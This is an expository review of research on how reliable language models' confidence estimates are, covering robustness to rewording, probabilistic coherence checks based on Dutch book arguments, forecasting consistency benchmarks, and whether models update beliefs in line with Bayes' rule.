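Xia and colleagues tested their ten confidence methods with eleven models on four sets of factual questions. They measured robustness using ten versions of the prompt, and stability and sensitivity using ten sampled answers per question. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers meant the same thing. The table gives some of their results on one set, PopQA, averaged over the models.

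| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same likelihood, rescaled | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probe on the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
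| Probe on the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Robustness and stability are high throughout, and sensitivity is low. When the answer's meaning changed, the gap between two stated confidences was only about seven percentage points larger than usual.

The researchers suggest that a method is more sensitive if it uses information from near the end of the answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a probe at that point had a sensitivity of 0.21, compared with 0.00 for the probe that reads only the question.

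Part of the pattern comes from how the measures work. The rescaled method in the table uses Platt scaling, which adjusts the likelihoods with a simple formula fitted to other questions. Rescaling improved calibration. It left AUROC unchanged because the formula doesn't change the order of a model's answers. But it also moved the values closer together, which raised stability and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.04. A method with low sensitivity may therefore still rank answers well.

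A method also gets the same sensitivity score whether it gives the higher confidence to the right diagnosis or the wrong one. And if a clot and a muscle injury are equally likely, the correct confidence is 50% for each, which scores zero. Because the measures don't require right answers, which Xia and colleagues present as an advantage, a low sensitivity score is only a warning sign.

The high robustness scores also warrant some caution. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions around the questions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". The measure also excludes prompts that led to a different answer, which are the cases where wording had the most effect.

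To see whether the new measures add anything to the usual scores, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures rank the same items. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree. Sensitivity and AUROC had a tau of 0.26, so they agreed on about 63% of pairs, ignoring ties. The ECE and the Brier score had a tau of 0.64, or agreement on about 82% of pairs. None of the measures correlated meaningfully with accuracy. Larger models did slightly better on the new measures, though not consistently.

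### Rewording as a source of information

Variation between wordings, like variation between runs, can help to estimate uncertainty. If a tester samples only one wording, and the model happens to be unusually confident under that wording, more samples won't reveal the problem. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore spreads its samples over several paraphrases and uses the variation among all the answers to estimate uncertainty.

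With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, six samples of one wording gave an AUROC of 0.790, and one sample of each of six wordings gave 0.849. Twelve samples of one wording reached only 0.835. On Natural Questions, the gain with six samples was smaller, from 0.668 to 0.696. Cox and colleagues describe these gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well the uncertainties separate right answers from wrong ones. They didn't test whether the uncertainties matched the error rates.

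The method also shows how much of the uncertainty is due to wording, because the total variance splits into two parts:

Total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between wordings

Suppose the model answers "a clot" in 90% of runs under one wording and in 30% under another. If we count a clot as 1 and anything else as 0, the variance is 0.09 under the first wording and 0.21 under the second, an average of 0.15. The variance between the two wordings is 0.09, which is 38% of the total variance of 0.24. Cox and colleagues did the same calculation for free-text answers, using a list of numbers to represent each answer's meaning.

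With few samples, chance alone makes the wordings look different. For a model unaffected by wording, Cox and colleagues put the expected share at one divided by the number of samples per wording, or 17% for six samples. On TriviaQA, with two wordings, the share was 34% for the base version of Llama 2 and 38% for the chat version. Spreading twelve samples over six wordings raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. This fits earlier evidence that post-training distorts a model's probabilities, though all these models are now old.

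The result depends on who writes the paraphrases, because the calculation gives every paraphrase equal weight, while real users prefer some wordings to others. Like semantic entropy, the calculation also misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

### A limit on how far rewording can move a model

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proved a theorem about the effect of presentation. The tester decides in advance which replies express which meanings, adds up the model's probabilities for each meaning, drops replies that express none of them, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Let d be the distance between the model's reply probabilities under two wordings, defined as the largest difference in the probability of any set of replies. Let m be a minimum for the total probability, under each wording, of replies that express a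 listed meaning. Then the distance between the two sets of meaning probabilities is at most

2d / m

and never more than 1. If d is 0.01 and every reply expresses a listed meaning, the probabilities of the meanings can differ by at most 0.02.

Rescaling can increase the distance, but grouping replies by meaning can't, because the differences in probability for replies with the same meaning either add up or cancel. Suppose 90% of replies under both wordings are "see a doctor", which names no diagnosis. The rest are 6% "a clot" and 4% "a pulled muscle" under the first wording, and 4% "a clot" and 6% "a pulled muscle" under the second. The reply probabilities differ by only 0.02. After rescaling to leave out "see a doctor", a clot has a 60% chance under the first wording and 40% under the second, a difference of 0.20. The theorem's limit here is 0.40.

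The theorem assumes that the tester uses the same grouping for both wordings and that m is above zero. It doesn't show that a paraphrase leaves a model's replies nearly unchanged. The tester has to measure how much the replies change, because the amount of editing is a poor guide. A long paraphrase may leave the answer the same, while a single "not" reverses it. In Dixon's illustration, the distance is 0.01 for a paraphrase and 0.65 for a negation. For the negation, 2d/m is more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit. The theorem also doesn't imply that the probabilities are right under either wording.

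Dixon measured how presentation affected two small OpenAI models, running 24 scenarios twice each. Under ordinary paraphrase, the estimated probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. When Dixon kept the same information but put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, the figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%, a drop that a test that only swaps synonyms would have missed.

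### Did the meaning really stay the same?

The window seat in the table at the start of this section is weak evidence of a clot, even though it looks irrelevant. Passengers by the window tend to get up less often, and sitting still for hours raises the risk. A model that became slightly more confident after reading about the seat would be reasoning well, but it would lose points on the test.

Wording can also carry information about the person who chose it. Someone who writes "DVT" probably has medical training and may already have seen something suspicious, so a slightly higher probability of a clot could be justified. If two wordings carry the same information, giving a different probability for each is a form of incoherence, which the next section covers.

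Paraphrases that accidentally change the right answer make models look more fragile than they are. Suppose rewording really flips 3% of a model's answers, and another 5% of the paraphrases change the right answer. If the model answers those altered questions correctly, the test counts its answers as errors, and the measured rate is about 8%. A perfectly robust model would still have a measured rate of 5%, so this problem matters more as models improve.

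Testers have several ways to reduce such errors, and each has a drawback. Golikov and colleagues used rules that a program can reverse, which loses no information but produces text that nobody would write. Xia and colleagues left the questions unchanged, which keeps the meaning but makes the test easy. Others ask a second model to check each rewrite. Ishraq and colleagues had one model write the rewrites and three check them by solving them again, but the resulting labels failed quality standards that the researchers had set in advance. Checking by solving may also discard valid rewrites that are hard for the checkers, and these could be the most likely to expose a fragile answer.

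A very large drop in accuracy after rewording is a reason to read the rewrites. Ishraq and colleagues report that, on a set of easier maths problems, rewrites labelled "domain" cut an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by at least 25 points on 86% of the problems it had solved. Either the model was very fragile or many of the rewrites were faulty, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

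Errors by a judging model affect Xia and colleagues' measures in a less obvious way. If GPT-4o wrongly labels "DVT" and "a blood clot" as different answers, "DVT" will probably end up in a small group of its own. Sensitivity is calculated using the smallest group, so it may then compare two names for the same diagnosis and show little difference. If GPT-4o instead groups "a pulled muscle" with the three clot answers from the earlier example, stability falls from 0.92 to 0.85, even though the method correctly gave the muscle injury a lower confidence.

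Both mistakes lower the scores of a method that tells answers apart, while a method that always gives the same confidence still scores 1 and 0 regardless of the judge's output. The judge's mistakes could therefore explain some of the low sensitivity that Xia and colleagues found. Reading a sample of the smallest groups by hand would show how much, since wrongly separated answers tend to end up there.

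## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Suppose a model gives one doctor a 50% probability that the woman with the swollen calf has a clot, and gives another doctor a 60% probability that she doesn't. Each number looks plausible by itself, but they add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.

### The rules and the bets behind them

Elementary probability theory rests on three axioms. A probability is never negative. A statement that must be true has a probability of 1. If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Tests of language models mostly use four rules, in which P(A) is the probability that A is true:

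- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Implication: if A (a clot above the knee) implies B (a clot anywhere in the leg), then P(A) is at most P(B).
- Conjunction: P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.
- Conditioning: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The first three follow from the axioms, and the fourth is the usual definition of P(B given A).

A forecaster who breaks these rules can lose money to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 built the Dutch book argument on this fact, treating a probability as a fair price. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the argument to test models and spells out the assumption: an agent that gives A a probability of 50% should be willing to pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, and to sell such a ticket for 50 cents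 or more. If a model gives "clot" 50% and "no clot" 60%, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each, for 50 and 60 cents. Only one ticket pays out, so the model spends $1.10 and gets back $1, whatever the scan finds. If the two probabilities added up to 90%, the bettor would buy both tickets from the model instead.

Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss for a model that breaks the other rules. Suppose the model gives 30% to a clot above the knee and 20% to a clot anywhere in the leg. The bettor sells it a ticket on the first and buys one from it on the second. Whenever the first ticket pays, so does the second, so the bettor keeps at least the 10-cent difference in price. The bet for the conditioning rule uses a ticket on "above the knee, given a clot", which refunds its price if there is no clot. Suppose the model prices a clot at 50 cents, the conditional ticket at 50 cents and a clot above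 the knee at 40 cents, instead of the 25 cents the rule requires. The bettor sells the model the 40-cent ticket, then buys the conditional ticket and half a ticket on a clot. Whether the clot is above the knee, below it or absent, the bettor gains 15 cents.

In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse: against probabilities that obey the rules, no such book exists.

Philosophers have raised several objections to the argument, the simplest being that nobody has to bet. People may dislike gambling, or value a second dollar less than the first, without any fault in their beliefs. Defenders answer that a forecaster who puts two different prices on the same thing is inconsistent even if nobody bets, and that the bets only expose the inconsistency.

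Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the argument adds up the prices of separate bets, even though someone could consider each bet fair on its own and still refuse to take both. That defence only works for someone who can see both bets, which a model can't do if it answers each question in a new conversation.

Alan Hájek pointed out in 2005 that incoherence can also bring a sure profit, since a model that sold both tickets would collect $1.10 and pay out $1. He repaired the argument by counting bets that an agent considers better than fair as well as those it considers exactly fair. Coherent agents can then earn a sure profit too, for example by paying 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1, but only incoherent agents can suffer a sure loss.

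Losing money is also a practical failure, whereas a probability is meant to be accurate. James Joyce answered this objection in 1998 by developing a result of de Finetti's that doesn't involve bets. If we score the two probabilities by squared error, as the Brier score does, 50% and 60% get a total penalty of 0.61 if the woman has a clot and 0.41 if she doesn't. With 45% and 55%, the penalties would be lower in both cases, at 0.605 and 0.405. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a lower penalty whatever happens. The improvement here is only 0.005, though, and 45% may still be a bad estimate.

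### From single checks to a common unit

Checks like these are most useful in forecasting, where the right answers don't exist yet. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing a model's judgments for logical consistency when nobody can verify them. For example, if a forecaster gives a 50% chance that Donald Trump will be elected president and a 70% chance that someone else will, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, because they add up to 120%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed simple checks of this kind.

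But each check had its own ad hoc score, so a failure on negation was hard to compare with a failure on implication. Most of the scores were also linear. They penalized probabilities of 50% and 60% for a statement and its negation as much as 89% and 1%, because both totals miss 100% by ten points. The second pair is arguably much worse, because 89% for the statement implies an 11% chance that it is false, eleven times the 1% the model gave for the negation.

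*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) replaces these scores with a single measure, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee. A bettor free to choose any stakes could make this profit as large as they liked, so the paper sets the payments by a logarithmic rule. A bettor who moves the probability of A from a to p earns ln p − ln a if A is true, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) if it is false.

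For negation, let a be the model's probability for A and b its probability for not A. The bettor moves them to p and 1 − p, which add up to one, and earns

2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)] if A is true, or

2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b] if A is false.

Raising p improves the first result and worsens the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for that p gives

Violation = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

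With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the two roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and the violation is 0.010. The bettor's best choice of p is about 0.45, which is almost the same correction as under squared error.

The researchers used this case as the threshold, so a model fails a check if the violation is 0.01 or more. The pair 50% and 51% scores 0.0001 and passes. The pair 89% and 1% scores 0.057 and fails, because the logarithm penalises disagreements near certainty more heavily. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but some tolerance is necessary. Paleka and colleagues point out that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

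### Ten checks and later accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied the measure to ten rules. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a model write another 1,000 from news articles. Every question was settled in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related sets, and a further check rejected faulty sets. Each forecaster answered every question in a separate request. The forecasters included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-mini.

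The table gives o1-mini's failure rate on the questions from the forecasting sites and the correlation, across forecasters, between violation size and Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to make worse forecasts.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failed | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
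| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits for conjunction | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum or 1 | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
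| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The failure rates are out of date. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a later comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly.

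The correlations are of more lasting interest because they help show whether coherence can be used to estimate accuracy before the outcomes are known. Over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 for the site questions and 0.49 for the news questions. Some of this reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college-level exam questions, which don't test coherence, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. By this measure, the coherence checks were only slightly more informative about accuracy than the exam results.

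The researchers' other measure did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. It compares the model's answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster who draws possible worlds at random and reports how often each event happens in them. The score is the number of standard deviations between the model's answers and the closest ones such a forecaster would report.

The link may vary so much between checks because a forecaster can pass some of them by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that such a forecaster would pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Working through the table shows that it passes seven of the ten. It fails only the "but" check, where 50% would have to equal 100%, and the two conditional checks, where 50% would have to equal 25% or 12.5%. These three checks have the highest correlations on the news questions. On the site questions, the two conditional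 checks again have the highest correlations, although the "but" check's correlation is weak.

A model that knows little and stays near 50% looks coherent on most checks but forecasts badly, which weakens the link between coherence and accuracy and could even reverse it. Conditional checks require the model to spread its probabilities, which is hard to do correctly without some idea of how the events are connected. Chance probably also explains part of the variation, because the study had few forecasters.

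The checks also work on questions that have not yet resolved, for which no Brier score can be computed. The same team released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

### Less confidence in an easier question

*Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, introduces CoherenceBench, which tests for contradictions in answers to ordinary factual questions. The main finding, described in the first section, is that a Qwen model's confidence was lower on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, when confidence was measured by agreement among samples.

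A fall in confidence is a contradiction only if the model already had the first step right. Suppose one question is where a film's director was born, and a shorter, easier version names the director. If the model is 90% sure that Smith directed the film and certain that Smith was born in Paris, it should be at least 90% confident that the director was born in Paris. But if the director was Jones, the shorter question names Jones, whose birthplace the model may not know. Its confidence may then fall from 90% to perhaps 40% because it was wrong about the film, without breaking any rule of probability. Some of the 31% may therefore be factual mistakes rather than contradictions, and the test would be fairer if it used only films whose director the model knows.

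Chance adds more false violations. If the model's true rate of agreement were 75% on both questions, sixteen samples of each would show lower agreement on the easier one about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that chance doesn't explain the violations, because the effect of rewording grew by 16% when they increased the number of samples from four to sixteen. But the rewording effect is a different measure, and it doesn't show how much of the 31% violation rate is due to chance. In smaller tests of five other models, the violation rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of seven to nine percentage points.

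Another CoherenceBench result is harder to dismiss. The Qwen model answered each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and gave a confidence for each answer. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the confidences for its different answers should add up to 1. The totals missed 1 by an average of 5.1 when the model stated its confidence, which means they were around six, and by 4.1 when confidence was measured as the probability of the token "True". The model was nearly certain of several different answers to the same question, each given in a separate conversation. A judging model that sometimes counted one answer twice could hardly produce so large an excess.

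The same habit makes a model look good on the conditioning rule. A model that gives 100% to everything satisfies the rule exactly, since 1 = 1 × 1. Stated confidence differed from the product by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for confidence measured by agreement among samples.

The paper's data do not fully support its summary claim that common ways of reducing calibration error leave these violations unchanged. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its average violation of the product rule by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144, though the effect of rewording hardly changed. Of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the one with extra training on human preferences was somewhat better calibrated, but its violations of the product rule were 15% larger.

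### Separate conversations and a shared one

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested whether models become more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. They used questions about future events to build ten scenarios for each of three rules. For negation, they asked whether an event would happen and whether it would not. For implication, they asked about six nested events, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75% and so on up to 95% of the Donbas. For paraphrase, they asked about one event in two wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B answered the questions in separate conversations and then in a single one.

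In separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of holding at least 70% of Donbas and an 80% chance of holding at least 75%. In a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in only 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. (The paper's main experiments, on how models update their beliefs, belong to the next section.)

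The rates for separate conversations are hard to interpret because the researchers counted every deviation, however small. For example, Gemini gave 50% to a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a victory by anyone else. On the arbitrage measure, that pair scores 0.0025, a quarter of the threshold that Paleka's team used. The Taiwan pair also counts as one violation, but it scores 0.079, nearly eight times the threshold.

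The experiment also had no control for ordinary variation between runs, which can by itself give two wordings of a question different answers.

A few of the pairs are also faulty. In one, the two outcomes are that Elon Musk is removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and that he still has the job on 1 January 2027. He could also resign, so the two probabilities should add up to less than one. Another pair, about courts and postal ballots, uses "block" and "strike down" as equivalents. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen2.5's answers of 70% and 60% are coherent, although the paper lists them as a violation.

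These criticisms affect the comparison between the two settings less than they affect the rates, because both settings used the same pairs. The comparison shows that a model that has just given 35% can usually work out that the opposite should get 65%.

Li and colleagues did measure the variation between repeats. They tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that replies with a probability instead of text. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, and they asked in separate requests whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but over 480 such pairs their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Variation between repeats alone would have produced an error of about 0.013, so most of the error had another cause. The wording may have been partly responsible, because Jev's probabilities for "not X" and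 "either Y or Z", which are equivalent when exactly one label applies, also differed by 0.060.

The comparison between Jev and Qwen3.8-27B depended on how Qwen's probabilities were obtained. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Qwen's token probabilities missed that total by 0.293 on average, usually by being too low, and in 196 of the 480 pairs they favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Its stated probabilities missed by 0.122, and their total was on average slightly too high. Since the same model erred in opposite directions, at least some of the incoherence must come from the method used to obtain the probabilities.

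Putting all ten questions about an item into one request did not reduce Jev's error, which stayed at 0.064. This doesn't contradict the Gemini and Gemma results, because those models could read their earlier numbers. Jev may have answered each bundled question independently, though its design is not public.

### A more favourable verdict

A year earlier, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, had judged the logical consistency of most models already reliable and "largely mature". They tested the models with Prophet Arena, which collects live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. One score was the share of events with mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the winner of a championship, for which a model's probabilities added up to about 1. All the models scored between 0.993 and 0.996. The other score used chains of outcomes in which each implies the next, such as bitcoin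 rising above $220,000 and above $200,000. The share of neighbouring pairs whose probabilities were in the right order ranged from 0.901 for Grok 3 Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.995 on both, even though it violated the rules in many of Filbry's separate conversations. Most of this contrast comes from how the tests work.

| Test | How the model answers | What counts as a failure | Failures |
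|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Each question in its own request | A violation of 0.01 or more | 18% to 66% for o1-mini, depending on the check and the questions |
| Filbry and colleagues, separate | Each question in its own conversation | Any deviation | Usually above 50% |
| Filbry and colleagues, together | One conversation, with earlier answers visible | Any deviation | 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one in 30 for Gemma 4 |
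| Yang and colleagues | All outcomes in one reply, with market prices shown | A neighbouring pair in the wrong order, or a total outside a small tolerance | Up to 10% for order, under 1% for totals |

In Prophet Arena, a model can make its probabilities add up as it writes them. It also sees the current market prices, which traders have already made roughly coherent, so it could pass by staying close to them. The result also depends on whether pairs or whole chains are scored. If a model puts 90.1% of neighbouring pairs in the right order and its errors are independent, a chain of six outcomes will contain at least one error 41% of the time. Grok 3 Mini would not look mature if it were scored by whole chains, as in Filbry's test.

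In a Prophet Arena experiment on 100 events, Yang and colleagues asked five models separately for the probabilities of "yes" and "no", then combined the two answers into one estimate. If each pair had added up to 100%, combining them would have changed nothing, but calibration improved for four of the five models. The researchers took this as evidence that models lean towards "yes", although averaging out random variation could account for part of the improvement.

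### Is coherence across conversations a fair demand?

Matta and colleagues argue that a model's answers to related questions should fit together even when the questions come up in different conversations. The questions are still about the same world, they say, so anyone who thinks "rain and cold" more likely than "rain" is making a mistake. This standard may seem unfair because a model, unlike a person, usually can't remember what it said in an earlier conversation, but they don't accept that as an excuse.

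They are right that coherence doesn't strictly require memory. A table with one probability for every possible condition of the patient would give coherent answers without storing any questions. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also stay the same in every conversation. But the model works out each estimate afresh through a series of random draws, rather than looking it up, and nothing keeps the estimates consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues similarly conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation that their answers share. They also cite the philosopher Simon Goldstein's argument that sampling probabilities in this way rules out ideal rationality.

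Exact coherence across conversations is therefore too much to expect of a system that samples its answers. But its violations of coherence should reasonably be no larger than the variation in its answers when the same question is repeated. Jev's violations were about five times as large as that variation.

How much a violation matters depends on how the user combines the answers. A doctor who asks every question in one conversation needs the answers to be coherent only within that conversation. A hospital that sends each question separately and acts on any probability above 50% needs them to be coherent across conversations. In 57 of the 480 pairs that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation were on the same side of 50%, so a hospital using this rule would have accepted both or rejected both.

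A tester can also miss the problem by looking at only one conversation. Suppose Gemini answers the Taiwan question first, giving a blockade 35% and then no blockade 65%. In another conversation the questions come in the opposite order, and it gives no blockade 88% and then a blockade 12%. Each conversation is coherent, but the two probabilities of a blockade differ by 23 points. To catch this, a tester has to reverse the order of the questions and compare the conversations.

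### Coherent and wrong

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as the first section's example of a 5% chance of a clot showed, because coherence depends only on how the answers relate to each other.

A model can also pass a consistency test by endorsing neither a statement nor its negation. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that such a model never contradicts itself but is useless for reasoning, so they measure both how consistent a model is and how far it commits itself. This is the same precaution as checking a confidence measure's sensitivity as well as its stability.

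Removing contradictions also doesn't bring a model much closer to the truth. For the pair 50% and 60%, it was guaranteed to reduce the penalty by only 0.005, from at least 0.41. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve. This result is discussed further in the section on training.

Incoherent probabilities, by contrast, always contain an error, and a test can sometimes identify it without the right answers. Exactly one of three labels applied to each item that Li and colleagues used, so Jev's probabilities for single labels should have averaged one third, but they averaged 0.380. They were therefore about five percentage points too high on average, and anyone using Jev for such questions could correct for that average error. They would need the right answers to find out which labels had received the extra probability.

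## Do conclusions follow the evidence?

A model's probabilities can add up correctly at every moment and still change by the wrong amount. Suppose a model gives the woman with the swollen calf a 60% chance of a clot before a blood test and 95% after a positive result. If it also gives her a 40% chance of no clot before the test and 5% after, its probabilities add up to 100% both times, but the rise from 60% to 95% is justified only if the test is as strong as Bayes' rule requires for that change.

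### Bayes' rule and one blood test

The first section worked out the effect of a clear scan by counting patients, and Bayes' rule expresses that count as a formula. Suppose the blood test is positive for two thirds of patients with a clot and a quarter of patients without one. Of 100 patients like this woman, 40 with a clot and 10 without one test positive, so a positive result should raise the probability from 60% to 80%. In symbols,

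P(clot given positive) = P(positive given clot) × P(clot) / P(positive)

which here is 2/3 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.8. Of the 50 patients who test negative, 20 have a clot, so a negative result should lower the probability to 40%.

The starting probability is called the prior and the revised one the posterior. The probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, such as the two thirds here, is a likelihood. A posterior of 95% would require positive results to be about 13 times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one. In this test they are less than three times as common, so the model raised its probability too much.

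### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

The two results of this test are equally likely, so the model's expected probability after the test is the average of 80% and 40%. That is 60%, which is where the model started. Bayes' rule guarantees this match for any test, if we weight each possible posterior by the chance of reaching it. A doctor who expects tomorrow's probability to average 70% therefore already has a reason to say 70% today. This is the expected-evidence check from the previous section, applied to a belief as it changes. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale.

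The rule applies to the average, so a belief may still be more likely to rise than to fall. A test might have a 90% chance of raising the probability from 60% to 65% and a 10% chance of cutting it to 15%, which still averages 60%. But a belief that rises whatever the evidence shows breaks the rule. If a model's confidence always grows as it reasons, the growth can't be a response to the results of that reasoning.

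A forecaster who updates correctly should expect its probability to stay the same on average. A tester can check this without knowing any right answers, by recording a model's probability before and after it reasons and seeing whether the first number predicts the change. However, the rule holds under the forecaster's own probabilities, like Dawid's theorem on calibration, while a tester averages over real questions. A perfect Bayesian who starts out overconfident will usually become less confident when good evidence arrives, so a predictable change can come from a bad prior as well as from bad updating. The rule also allows changes unrelated to the evidence. A model at 50% would pass if it tossed a coin and moved to 60% on heads and 40% on tails.

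### From coin flips to arguments

The first tests of the property on language models used data with no meaning. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) motivates the tests with the example of a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have results so far. If a model makes up results for some of the remaining patients, its prediction for the next real patient should on average stay the same, because made-up results contain no new information.

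In the main experiment, models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families saw 50 flips of a biased coin and continued the sequence. Most behaved much like a Bayesian reference model when they added 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but deviations were more frequent when they added 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated even over a short continuation.

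Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They also point out that small slips accumulate over a long sequence. With a 1% chance of a slip at each flip, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. The failures on long sequences may therefore show only that the models approximate Bayes' rule imperfectly.

A year later, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion with a similar set-up. Models broadly followed Bayes' rule as more flips were added to the prompt, and most of the remaining error came from biased priors. A model that starts with too high a probability of heads will be wrong for a while even if it updates perfectly.

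*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested beliefs about statements rather than coins. It scored each model by the correlation between its changes in belief and the changes that Bayes' rule predicts from its other probabilities. Larger pretrained models scored higher. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same score to games with hidden information and found that the score declined as the games went on. However, a correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size overall, so a model that always moved a third as far as it should would still get a perfect score.

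Most users care more about what happens when a model argues its way to a conclusion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, reason about three kinds of question: forecasts, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated how strongly the model believed the claim at each step. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

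Change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. When it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so beliefs spread apart as the model reasons. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the contested opinions. At an M of 0.103, the gap between beliefs of 80% and 20% grows by about six percentage points with every step of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely helped. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, so debate may reduce the problem for forecasts.

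A positive score can also result from sound reasoning. If a model's first estimates are too cautious, careful reasoning should move them away from 50%. To test this explanation, He and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy. Among the forecasting set-ups, those with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, the opposite of what we would expect if the moves away from 50% were justified. The researchers didn't establish the same link for paper reviews, and the opinion questions have no right answers to compare with.

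Random errors by the judging model are an unlikely explanation. If GPT-4o rates an early belief too high, the measured change is too low, which pushes M below zero. A systematic error is harder to rule out, because a judge might mistake a longer and more one-sided text for a stronger belief.

The most recent of these tests needs no judge. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B each answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single text, with the model's earlier answers visible to it. They read the probability of every option directly from the model. The model gets no new information between answers, so the average probabilities should stay the same. Instead they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the text began with five answers the model had given separately.

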